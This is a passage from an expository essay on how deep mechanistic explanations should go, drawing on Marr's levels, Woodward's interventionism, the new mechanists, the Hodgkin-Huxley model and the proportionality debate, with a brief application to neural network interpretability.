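# How deep should a mechanistic explanation go? Levels of understanding in neuroscience, cognitive science and neural network interpretability

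## What does it mean to explain something at a particular level?

Most things that scientists study have more than one correct explanation. A physiologist may explain a hand's movement by the contraction of muscle fibres, and a psychologist may explain it by the person's wish to type a letter. Philosophers of science call these explanations at different levels. Neuroscientists, psychologists, physicists and economists have long disagreed about which level their sciences should aim for. People who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, now have the same disagreement. They can inspect every number in such a program and have to decide how much of that detail an explanation needs.

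Two explanations of the same event can be compatible if they are at different levels, but they tend to compete if they are not. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to a collection of philosophical essays on levels of explanation, give the example of a bushfire. Either lightning or a discarded match started it, and very probably not both. But lightning and climate change can both explain the fire, one at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. Robertson and Wilson treat a level as a class of answers to explanatory questions, grouped by the relation "is at the same level as". This doesn't specify what puts two answers at the same level, and people use the word "level" in at least three senses.

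### Predicting, explaining and understanding

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The drop in air pressure explains both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists this case among the objections to an older theory that explaining an event means deriving it from a law and facts about the circumstances. A forecaster can derive the storm from the barometer reading and a reliable regularity, so under this theory it is hard to distinguish a prediction from an explanation.

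The difference is causation, which we can test with an intervention, meaning a change to one variable alone to see what else changes. (A variable is anything that can take at least two values.) The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this idea. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) describes and criticises his theory. On Woodward's theory, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances. Tickling causes laughter because changing the tickling can change the laughter, at least in a person who is neither furious nor in a coma. Pushing the barometer's needle by hand changes the reading but not the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the weather. Woodward thinks causal knowledge is explanatory because it lets us work out what would have happened had things been different.

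Causes can lie outside a system or inside it. A balloon expands because someone heated it. It also expands because its molecules move faster and strike the rubber harder. The second explanation describes a mechanism, which is a set of organised parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. A finished jigsaw puzzle has parts in a definite arrangement, but they do nothing to one another, so it is not a mechanism. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and which parts belong to it depends on the phenomenon we want to explain.

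Understanding, unlike explanation, is a state of a person, so an explanation can be entirely correct but too long for anyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes intelligibility among the norms of mechanistic explanation, along with relevance, correctness and completeness. Intelligibility means that a good model should produce understanding in people with the right background knowledge. Much of the disagreement about depth arises because each detail that makes an account more complete can also make it harder to understand.

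### Three senses of "level" in one cash register

The MIT researcher David Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain the best-known scheme of levels in cognitive science. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, he argues that fully understanding such a device means knowing what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical hardware it runs on.

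The register computes sums. Marr also asks why it should add prices and not, say, multiply them, and he answers with rules that any shopper would accept:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and it leaves the price of everything else unchanged.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect it either.
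- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr holds that these four conditions define addition. Strictly, some other operations also satisfy them, such as taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes, so we need a further rule, for instance that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. Marr is still right that we can say what the register should compute, and defend it, without knowing anything about how the machine works.

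The next level concerns how the register gets its answer, which requires a way to represent numbers and a procedure for combining them. With ordinary decimal numerals, the procedure is the one children learn at school. To add 37 and 25, you add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1, then add 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62. In binary, the same sum is 100101 plus 11001, which has more columns and a different rule for when to carry. The register would then be doing the same task with a different algorithm.

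The next level is the hardware. In a mechanical register, each digit may be a wheel with ten positions, and when the units wheel turns past 9, a tooth pushes the tens wheel forward one step. In an electronic register, transistors do the same job by switching voltages. Marr notes that a child adding with pencil and paper may be using the same algorithm as the transistors. When different lower-level arrangements produce the same upper-level state or function, philosophers call it multiple realisation. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) gives an example in which a mathematical formula describes roughly the same operation on an image that a piece of retina and a silicon chip perform.

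Marr considers whether the three levels are really independent and answers "Not really", although the theory of the task depends little on the other two. He had earlier counted four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), with an extra one at which one commits an algorithm to particular mechanisms before realising them in hardware.

Many people take "level" to refer to parts and wholes. The register contains an adding unit, the adding unit contains wheels, each wheel has teeth, and each tooth consists of grains of metal. This ordering is independent of Marr's. The rule for carrying, for example, is not a part of the register. All three of Marr's descriptions apply to the whole machine, and we could also give all three for the adding unit alone.

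The remaining sense is grain, or how finely a description divides the possible states of the same thing. A mechanic can record that the units wheel stands at 7, or that it has turned through 252.3 degrees. Both records describe the wheel at Marr's hardware level, but the first divides its possible states into ten and the second into thousands. Grain can also vary at the level of the task, since one can describe the register as getting bills right to the dollar or to the cent.

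A fault shows how the three orderings differ. Suppose the register adds 37 and 25 and prints 52. A programmer might say that it lost the carry from the units column, which would explain the error equally well in a machine made of gears or of transistors. A mechanic might say that a tooth on the units wheel has worn down and no longer reaches the next wheel. The mechanic has moved both from algorithm to hardware and from the whole machine to a small part of it. If she adds that the tooth is 0.4 millimetres too short, she changes only the grain, because she is still describing the same part of the hardware. She may need that figure for the repair, but not to answer a customer's question about the bill.

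### Two ways for an explanation to go deeper

Franklin-Hall separates two axes along which explanations of one event can differ in level. On the coarse-fine axis, explanations describe the same causal variable more or less exactly. One person says that a car crashed because it took a bend at 50 miles an hour, and that it would have stayed on the road at 20. Another says that it crashed because it was going faster than 30. Their two variables cannot vary independently, since any car travelling at 50 is also travelling above 30. By contrast, a wet road and an angry driver can each be present without the other, so they are separate causes, and choosing one of them to explain the crash is not choosing a level.

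Moving down the macro-micro axis means replacing a single causal claim with a network of them. A driver knows that pressing the pedal makes the car accelerate, and treats everything under the bonnet as a closed box. An engineer opens the box and describes the states of the parts and the causal connections between them.

"How deep should an explanation go?" combines two separate questions: how far to divide the system into parts, and how precisely to describe each variable. An engineer could draw every wheel and tooth in a cash register but record each wheel's position only as a digit from 0 to 9, which is micro but coarse. Another could leave the case shut and measure the force on each key to a hundredth of a newton, which is macro but fine. Both questions also apply to an algorithm, which can be described in one step or in twenty.

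An argument that settles one of the questions may have no bearing on the other. If the better explanation is the one that answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise, then including the internal mechanism always improves an explanation. Franklin-Hall points out that the engineer can answer every question the driver can, and can also say what would happen if the link between pedal and acceleration broke. The usual argument for staying at a higher level is proportionality, which requires a stated cause to include just enough detail to account for the effect. In its present form, this argument applies straightforwardly only to grain. Someone who says that "the details make no difference" may therefore have a good reason to describe the neurons or gears coarsely without yet having a reason to leave them out.

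### Do levels form a single ladder?

Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam gave the hierarchy of levels its classic form in 1958. It runs from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and multicellular living things to social groups. The things at each level are made of things from the level below, and Oppenheim and Putnam expected the laws of every science to reduce eventually to those of microphysics. In 1974 Jerry Fodor kept the hierarchy but rejected the reduction, arguing from multiple realisation, the idea that physically different things can belong to the same higher-level kind. For example, people can pay with shell beads, dollar bills or a signed cheque, and a law of economics may hold for all these exchanges although they have nothing physical in common.

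In "Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels", a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), Angela Potochnik also rejects the ladder of levels, arguing that the explanations scientists actually offer for one phenomenon seldom sit above or below one another. To explain a tendency to heightened aggression, for example, neuroscientists look for neural pathways, geneticists for genes, and sociologists for influences in the social environment. These are different causes of the same behaviour. Genes affect neural pathways but do not compose them, and the social environment is not made of either. The tidy cases in the philosophical literature, such as an atom-by-atom account of why a square peg will not fit a round hole, do not come from real research programmes. She adds that explanations cannot be ranked by generality either, because generality depends on which details a scientist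 leaves out, and two scientists may leave out different ones.

Potochnik also objects to Franklin-Hall calling the coarse-fine relation "vertical", because the word can lead readers to confuse how detailed a description is with how a whole is composed of parts. The objection is fair, and it supports separating the two questions about depth. Her wider argument is against a single hierarchy of levels for all the sciences. That argument is weaker when an investigator has already chosen a system and is deciding how much of its interior to describe, because the candidate explanations then do concern a whole and its parts.

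Materials science raises another problem for the ladder. Alexander Franklin, in another chapter of the same collection, considers the steel in a railway track. To predict whether it will fracture, engineers need to know about structures from the nanometre to the centimetre, including irregularities in the crystal that move and absorb energy. To explain how the same steel conducts electricity, they can work within a much narrower range of sizes. So the steel has no fixed list of levels. Franklin concludes that levels, if there are any, are local, meaning that they exist relative to a particular phenomenon. He concedes that this makes them so numerous that many people may find the concept fairly empty.

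Philosophers who study mechanisms had already adopted a local definition. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Carl Craver, a part's activity is at a lower level than the activity of the whole if it contributes to that activity. The tooth that carries a digit is one level below the register's adding. The spring that opens the cash drawer is also part of the register, but it is not at a lower level than the adding, because it contributes nothing to the sum. The definition doesn't determine whether the tooth is at the same level as a heart valve. Some critics count that as a defect, but the comparison isn't needed to decide how far to take a cash register apart.

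Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, doubts that any single account captures everything people mean by the word "level", but he does not want to give it up. His position is between that of the outright sceptics and that of William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology who holds that levels are sometimes real features of nature, but it is closer to Wimsatt's. In chemistry, for example, given the mass and charge of an atomic nucleus, further facts about its interior make no difference to how atoms combine. Chemists can ignore that interior because of a fact about nature, not only because it is convenient. But they cannot ignore how electrons behave, even though electrons are parts of molecules just as nuclei are. So knowing that something is a small part is not enough to tell whether its details matter.

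Sometimes no single level is enough. Woodward cites a model of major depression in men, by Kendler and colleagues, that includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent. None of these factors makes the others irrelevant. According to Woodward, only empirical work can show, before a full model exists, which cases are like chemistry and which are like depression.

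### What an artificial neural network is

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, a stored number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. It then adds up the results and applies a simple mathematical function to the total to get its activation, which it passes on. Activations change with the input, but the weights normally stay fixed after training. Programmers typically start with random weights and run a training procedure that gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps a very large number of times. Anyone with access to the finished network can read every weight, record every activation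 and intervene on any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But unlike the designers of a cash register, who chose its algorithm, the people who train a network choose only the task, the layout of the units and the training procedure. Someone has to discover afterwards what algorithm the trained weights carry out.

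## Does more mechanistic detail always make a better explanation?

A full record of every number in a neural network's computation would leave nothing out, but it may be a poor explanation, or an excellent one that is too long for us to follow. Philosophers have argued over which it is mostly with biological examples, especially the nerve cell. The debate centres on the "new mechanists", including Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Lindley Darden, who hold that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it.

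### What a mechanistic explanation has to contain

The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more exactly. But it does help explain why a balloon popped after someone warmed it with a hairdryer. That explanation is etiological, meaning that it cites an earlier cause. Explaining why gases expand at all requires a constitutive explanation, which describes the mechanism. Siegel and Craver say that mechanists demand a mechanism only for constitutive explanations, and that critics such as Woodward overlooked this.

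David Kaplan and Craver stated the demand in 2011 as the "model-to-mechanism mapping" requirement. The variables in a model must correspond to real parts, activities or features of organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A model that gives only a system's inputs and outputs fails the requirement. So does the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to make people sleep. Siegel and Craver describe the requirement as a minimum, in that a model has to reveal some details of the mechanism but doesn't have to include them all.

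### How to test whether a part matters

Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* gives a test, mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part's activity is relevant if the part lies within the whole, changing the part's activity can change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does can change the part's activity. In practice, researchers change what the whole does by giving it the input that sets it going. To find out whether a brain region contributes to remembering, neuroscientists can stimulate or remove it and see what happens to memory. They can also set people a memory task and see whether the region becomes more active. Stopping the heart would end remembering too, but a memory task leaves the heart pumping much as before, so the heart is only a background condition.

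Any one of these experiments can mislead. According to Siegel and Craver, a region may become active only because it receives signals from the region that performs the function. Removing tissue can make the neighbouring tissue swell, and stimulation can spread. A claim about what would happen under an intervention can therefore be true without helping to explain how memory works. Mechanists still debate what, besides the truth of such claims, makes a part relevant.

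### Are mechanists committed to "more details are better"?

Darden calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a "sketch". She warns that scientists sometimes cover its gaps with filler terms, which make the explanation look complete. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley (2020) cites this as perhaps the most explicit sign that mechanists prefer detail. If every gap is a fault, filling one always improves the explanation. Critics object that scientists routinely leave out most of what they know about a mechanism and don't think their explanations are worse for it.

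Craver has denied holding that more details are always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, so scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. The notes question in what sense such an explanation is an ideal if perhaps nobody should ever realise it. The reply also concedes much to his critics, since it implies that the complete explanation would be better for anyone able to take it in.

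Craver and Kaplan gave a stronger reply in 2020. *Compare and Contrast* (Kohár and Krickel 2020) reports their view that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and a specific alternative. Suppose a nerve impulse makes a muscle contract. If we ask why the muscle contracted after two milliseconds rather than four, the thickness of the nerve fibre matters, because impulses travel faster along thicker fibres. The thickness hardly matters if we ask why the muscle contracted rather than staying slack, because a slower impulse would also have arrived.

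Craver and Kaplan call the set of all and only the factors relevant to a given contrast its "Salmon-complete" explanation. They named it after Wesley Salmon, who thought of explanations as structures in the world rather than representations of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. So nobody has to write the whole set down. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of the set explains more, but adding a fact from outside the set adds nothing. Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini similarly argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out a good deal. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, concludes that even some of the most detailed models in neuroscience should contain only causally relevant detail.

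### Every part has parts

This reply may only delay the problem. Kohár and Krickel discuss what they call the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection, which concerns the parts of parts. The textbook account of a nerve cell shows how the objection arises. A neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, binds to channels in the cell's membrane and opens them. Sodium ions rush in and change the voltage, which opens more channels further along. The voltage change travels to the far end of the cell, where calcium enters and small packets release neurotransmitter to the next cell.

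The channels pass the test of mutual manipulability, but so do their atoms. A channel is a protein whose shape depends on the bonds between its atoms. Altering those bonds can keep the channel shut and so prevent the release, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter makes the atoms move. A contrast lets us ignore any atom whose position makes no difference to whether the channel opens, but it gives us no reason to ignore atoms in general.

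Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen have proposed that explanations form a cascade. The channels explain the cell's behaviour, and the parts of a channel explain something different, the channel's opening. Neither explanation replaces or extends the other. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, answers that mechanists cannot simply assume this. They reject the closed-box description of a cell and say that we gain something by breaking the cell into parts. We would seem to gain more of the same by breaking those parts down further, so mechanists have to say why we should stop, which she calls the stop problem.

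Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, agree that mechanists need a stopping point, because otherwise an explanation of spatial memory would have to go down to fundamental physics. They add that anyone who takes explanations to be objective cannot let taste decide where to stop. Siegel and Craver, writing after the 2020 reply, still list the correct stopping level as an open question. Craver and Kaplan have a good answer to the charge that they want irrelevant detail, but they have not shown how far down the relevant detail goes.

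### Explanations that work by leaving things out

Many philosophers think that omitting detail can itself improve an explanation, though they disagree about why. Clarke finds that they mean four different things by "abstract" (*The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*).

The best-known example is Hilary Putnam's peg and hole. In Bradley's version, a square peg with one-inch sides will not go through a round hole one inch across, because the peg measures about 1.41 inches from corner to corner. One could in principle deduce that the peg will stick from the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, but Putnam thinks the geometry is the better explanation.

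Craver and Kaplan can agree with Putnam about the list, because the question is why the peg sticks rather than passes through, and moving a few molecules inside it would not let it through. But the peg must also be rigid, since soft clay would squeeze into the hole, and it is rigid because of the forces between its molecules. Someone who thinks the parts of relevant parts are also relevant will want to include those forces. Putnam would say it is enough to know that the peg is rigid. So mechanists can leave out the irrelevant detail in this example, but it again raises the problem of where to stop.

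Levy and Bechtel's *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* defends a kind of abstraction that keeps the causal connections in a mechanism and drops most of what is known about the parts. One example is a pattern studied in bacterial genes. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and the product of Y are both active. If X is active only briefly, too little of Y's product builds up, and Z stays off. If X stays active for longer, Z comes on after a delay. When X stops, Z goes off at once. The circuit therefore ignores brief signals, as long as Y's product builds up slowly enough, and we can work this out without knowing which proteins are involved.

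This explanation meets the mapping requirement, because X, Y and Z stand for real genes and the connections stand for real causal influences. Siegel and Craver say that a model of a mechanism's organisation counts as a constitutive explanation even if it omits details about specific parts, "however incomplete and unsatisfying it may be". But if we want to know why the circuit ignores brief signals, most of the chemistry is irrelevant, and "incomplete" seems too harsh.

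Krickel and colleagues discuss a harder case, a study by Yu and colleagues (2017) that modelled the brains of people with and without Alzheimer's disease as networks of 90 regions, using measurements of brain rhythms in five frequency bands. The study scored each region's centrality by how strongly it was connected across all the bands. In the patients, the regions that are most central in healthy brains had lost the most centrality, and patients in whom these regions were less central did worse on cognitive tests. This correlation does not yet show that lost centrality causes the decline. If it does, Krickel and colleagues argue, listing every connection in every patient would not improve the explanation, because the lists would differ from patient to patient, while the loss of centrality is common to them all. This is a problem for mechanists because they usually explain the properties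 of a whole by the properties of its parts, and a region's centrality depends on the entire network.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice raise a more radical objection with what they call minimal models. In one of their examples, imaginary particles hop between the points of a six-sided grid. At each step, a particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel, and particles that meet head-on leave in new directions. Real molecules behave in more complicated ways, but the average behaviour of many of these particles reproduces how real fluids flow, including the way a liquid in a pipe moves fastest along the middle. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation lies in a demonstration that nearly all the details of any fluid make no difference at large scales, rather than in the model's resemblance to a real fluid. Physicists can sometimes give such a demonstration with a mathematical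 technique called renormalisation.

A mechanist can reply that the model does share something important with water, since in both, particles interact only locally and conserve momentum when they collide. Batterman and Rice respond that listing shared features doesn't explain why those features are enough. Marc Lange has objected that their account risks becoming the view they reject, on which the shared features are what explain the behavior. I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. If we ask why water flows faster in the middle of a pipe than at the edge, the local interactions are a good answer. If we ask why water, oil and a grid of imaginary particles all do the same thing, we need to know why their differences don't matter, and we can't learn that from the mechanism in just one of them.

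### Leaving detail out of the rule

Bradley argues that omitting details has no special virtue. A good explanation contains as much information as possible, but leaving out a detail sometimes makes an explanation more informative. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone else's cough would have annoyed her just as much. The explanation consists of a fact, that Bob coughed, and a conditional that links coughing to her annoyance. The conditional "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because the first entails the second but not the other way round. The fact is more informative with the detail included, because "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed". Bradley's ideal explanation therefore combines the specific fact that Bob coughed with the general conditional that the conductor is annoyed if anyone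 coughs.

This explains why we are drawn both to more detail and to less. It also shows what is wrong with some high-level terms. If "poison" means anything that disturbs an organism, we learn less from "poisons cause death" than from "cyanide causes death". So Bradley, like the mechanists, distrusts labels like "dormitive virtue", though for a different reason.

But the argument has limited use for mechanisms. Bradley discusses explanations of single events and sets aside explanations of general laws, whereas mechanists mostly want to explain what a system can regularly do. His standard also ignores relevance, as he acknowledges. "Bob coughed on a Tuesday" is more informative than "Bob coughed", but the day has nothing to do with the conductor's annoyance. Craver and Kaplan would leave it out, and I think they would be right.

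### Did the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain the nerve impulse?

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to take an electrode inside it. They used a circuit that held the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value while they measured the current. From many such measurements they built this equation:

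I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current through the membrane. The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, multiplied by the difference between the voltage V and the voltage at which those ions would have no net flow.

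The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and turn the conductances up and down. For example, n obeys dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises a little, m increases quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls, shutting off the sodium, while n rises slowly and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again.

Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted these quantities to currents measured at fixed voltages. When they let the voltage vary freely in their calculations, they obtained an impulse of about the right size and shape, with a threshold and a recovery period. They calculated its speed as 18.8 metres per second and had measured 21.2. Tudor Baetu argues in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* that simulations can show whether a proposed mechanism contains enough to produce the phenomenon, and the model does well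 by that test.

In 1952 nobody knew what let ions through the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross wherever four charged particles had moved into position, which would account for n⁴. But they said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the extra complication. They warned that the success of their equations was not evidence that the equations were more than an empirical description of how the membrane's permeability changes. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann first recorded the current through single channels in 1976. Potassium channels turned out to have four subunits, so n⁴ has a rough physical counterpart that Hodgkin and Huxley could not have known about.

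Craver concludes that the model was a sketch. It correctly described the flows of ions and the forces driving them, but the equations for n, m and h summarised measurements without explaining why the conductances changed. In a passage that Krickel and colleagues quote, he says scientists at the time used "channel" as a filler term for a mechanism to be named later. Arnon Levy disagrees. In a 2014 paper on Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement, he argues that the model omits the molecules by design and explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of a great many small events in the membrane.

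Much of the disagreement goes away if we say what is being explained. The model explains why the voltage rises and falls as it does, given how the conductances respond to voltage. It doesn't explain why the conductances respond that way, as Hodgkin and Huxley recognised. The remaining disagreement is over whether explaining the conductances would also improve the explanation of the voltage. Levy has the better case, because any molecules that produced the same conductances would produce the same impulse. A mechanist who counts the parts of relevant parts as relevant too would still want the molecules included, because altering them can alter the conductances.

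### Which parts count?

Even if mechanists solved the stop problem, they would still have to say what counts as a part. Franklin-Hall illustrates this with deliberately bad explanations of why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter. One cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the binding of neurotransmitter but has no effect on what follows. Mechanists can reject this explanation by using Woodward's account of causation, as many do, but Franklin-Hall notes that they are then borrowing the solution. Another explanation divides the cell into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on to the end. Biologists would reject this explanation, even though it is true and describes organised parts that affect one another.

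Craver requires real components to be detectable by several independent methods, usable for changing other things, present in healthy cells, and stable in their properties. A quarter of a nerve cell meets all these conditions, and even keeps the relevant properties wherever the whole cell still works. If mechanists demanded the most stable parts possible, they would favour the basic particles of physics over proteins, many of which fall apart if the acidity changes much. Mutual manipulability doesn't rule out such chunks either, because changing one of them changes what the cell releases, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes the chunks.

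Some mechanists suggest that the right parts are the ones scientists in the field accept. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. This criterion would usually pick out the right parts, but it wouldn't explain what makes them right. The problem also affects Craver's local definition of levels, since we can't identify the level below a mechanism until we know what counts as one of its components. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen (2015) also finds the mechanists' account of levels fundamentally problematic.

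Craver and Kaplan have a reason to rank the quarter-cell explanation low, since it omits many relevant facts. We couldn't use it to predict, for instance, what would happen if a drug blocked the sodium channels. But an atom-by-atom account would contain those facts and many more, so by the same reasoning it would rank above the textbook explanation. To prefer the textbook explanation, mechanists need a further principle that counts against excessive detail. Proportionality is the obvious candidate, though Franklin-Hall argues separately that which explanation it favors depends on the variables we choose to compare.

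## Can a formal rule pick the right level of detail?

A precise rule for how much detail to include would let two people who agreed on the facts about a system work out how finely to describe it, without relying on training or taste. Several philosophers and at least one neuroscientist have proposed such rules, and much of the debate is about a thought experiment involving a pigeon.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

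In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the card was scarlet, or because the card was red. Most people prefer the second explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. In Yablo's terms, redness is proportional to the pecking, while "scarlet" is more specific than necessary to explain it.

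Philosophers disagree about how serious this fault is. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a picture hook that can hold 20 pounds and fails under a picture weighing 32. On a strict reading of the requirement, it is true that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, but false that it fell because it weighed 32. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, takes the milder view that both claims can be true but one explains better.

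In 2010 Woodward turned the idea into a principle with two clauses, which Blanchard (2020) examines in detail in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. Clause (a) requires an explanation to give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different. Clause (b) requires it to give only such information, so that any change in the cause, as described, would change the effect.

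To apply the principle, we have to write each explanation as a variable with listed values and an equation. Let PECK be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 if it doesn't.

| Cause variable | Values | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| SCARLET | 1 if the card is scarlet, 0 if it is any other colour | PECK = SCARLET |
| SHADE | a separate value for each shade | PECK = 1 for every shade of red, 0 for all others |
| RED | 1 if the card is any shade of red, 0 if it is any other colour | PECK = RED |
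| PAIR | 1 if the card is scarlet, 0 if it is cyan | PECK = PAIR |

SCARLET violates clause (a), because its equation implies that a crimson card would have stopped the pecking. SHADE makes no false predictions, but it violates clause (b), because swapping scarlet for crimson changes SHADE without changing PECK. RED satisfies both clauses.

### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall points out that PAIR also satisfies Woodward's principle. It has two values, each of which goes with a different outcome, and it describes the card more finely than RED does, so the principle as Woodward wrote it gives us no reason to prefer RED. She argues that we could construct a variable like PAIR for any event we want to explain, because the event happened in some exact circumstances and would not have happened in certain others.

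We could repair the rule by requiring the values of the cause variable to cover all the relevant possibilities. This would exclude PAIR, which leaves out green, crimson and every other colour, but it can also favour a worse explanation. Suppose this pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled its chin or offered it food. Let FULL be 1 if the pigeon sees red, is tickled or is fed, and 0 otherwise. The equation PECK = FULL is correct and covers more possibilities than PECK = RED, so under the repaired rule it is the better explanation. But knowing only that FULL was 1 doesn't tell us whether the pigeon pecked because it saw red, was tickled or was fed.

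Franklin-Hall adds an example from ecology. A biologist might explain a low rabbit population by a rise in the number of foxes the season before. Under the repaired rule, the biologist ought to cite a single factor: more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. The same problem arises for nearly every event, because nearly all of them could have happened in several ways. Franklin-Hall traces the problem to how freely Woodward's theory of causation lets us define variables.

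### Which interventions would have changed the outcome?

Blanchard replies that the repaired rule misses what Woodward takes to be the purpose of explanation, which is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. The PAIR explanation identifies one such intervention, replacing the scarlet card with a cyan card. We can work that out from the RED explanation too, since cyan is not red, and we can also work out that a green card would have stopped the pecking and a crimson one would not.

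FULL does not improve on RED in the same way. RED implies that changing only the colour of the card would have prevented the pecking. FULL doesn't imply this, because to set FULL to 0, an experimenter has to change the colour and also make sure that nobody tickles or feeds the bird. FULL is compatible with the pigeon having pecked because it was tickled, in which case a different card would have made no difference. Each explanation contains information that the other lacks, so coverage gives no reason to prefer either one.

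Blanchard then gives a reason to prefer RED. FULL suggests that preventing a tickle or a feeding might have prevented the pecking, even though nobody was tickling or feeding the pigeon. He calls the requirement to avoid such suggestions Specificity. Specificity doesn't favour "scarlet" over "red", because a card has only one colour at a time, so changing it to blue rules out every shade of red at once. It doesn't rule out tickling, which can accompany a card of any colour. Similarly, if Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it, the best explanation cites a speed above 3, and adding "or a bomb went off nearby" makes the explanation worse.

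This is a good answer for single events, the only cases Blanchard sets out to cover. He accepts that if someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the ways to make them peck is a perfectly appropriate reply. His answer therefore has the same limited use for mechanisms as Bradley's argument. His rule also assumes that we already know which variables are distinct, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. This is easy to judge for colours and tickles, but may be much harder in an unfamiliar system whose parts nobody has identified.

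### Woodward's revised principle

Woodward agreed that his earlier formulation was inadequate. His new principle is that, other things being equal, the better explanation of a given effect is the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on. Under this principle, RED is better than PAIR because PAIR leaves out most of the colours.

He replies that FULL merges three distinct variables. Blindfolding the pigeon would break the connection between colour and pecking but not the one between tickling and pecking. A diagram can represent this only if it has separate arrows to PECK from colour, tickling and food instead of a single arrow from FULL. So if we want to know what pecking depends on in general, we should list the three causes separately, much as a statistician would include three variables in a regression.

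Franklin-Hall had considered this answer and thought it conceded too much. Once we allow explanations with several variables, we can replace "red" with "scarlet rather than cyan" in the list and still cover the other causes. We can also add the steps between the eye and the beak, which improves the explanation for the same reason that opening the car's bonnet did. Woodward can reject the first change because the new list would omit most of the colours. The second is harder for him to reject, since pecking also depends on what happens in the nerves.

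The new principle has no equivalent of clause (b). Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had objected to that kind of requirement. In their example, a variable Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, we can still rightly say that this is why Y is 6. Similarly, without air resistance, a ball thrown at the same speed travels equally far at 30 degrees and at 60 degrees, but the angle still explains the distance. Without clause (b), however, SHADE and its equation are as good as RED, since together they describe the same dependence. Woodward accepts this, and says that proportionality permits the coarser variable without requiring it. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that we should give up the preference for RED.

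Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, make the issue more precise with information theory. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Their basic quantity is

I = H(effect) − H(effect given the cause).

H stands for uncertainty, and I is how much our uncertainty about the effect falls when we learn which value an intervention has given the cause. They measure proportionality by dividing I by the joint uncertainty about cause and effect.

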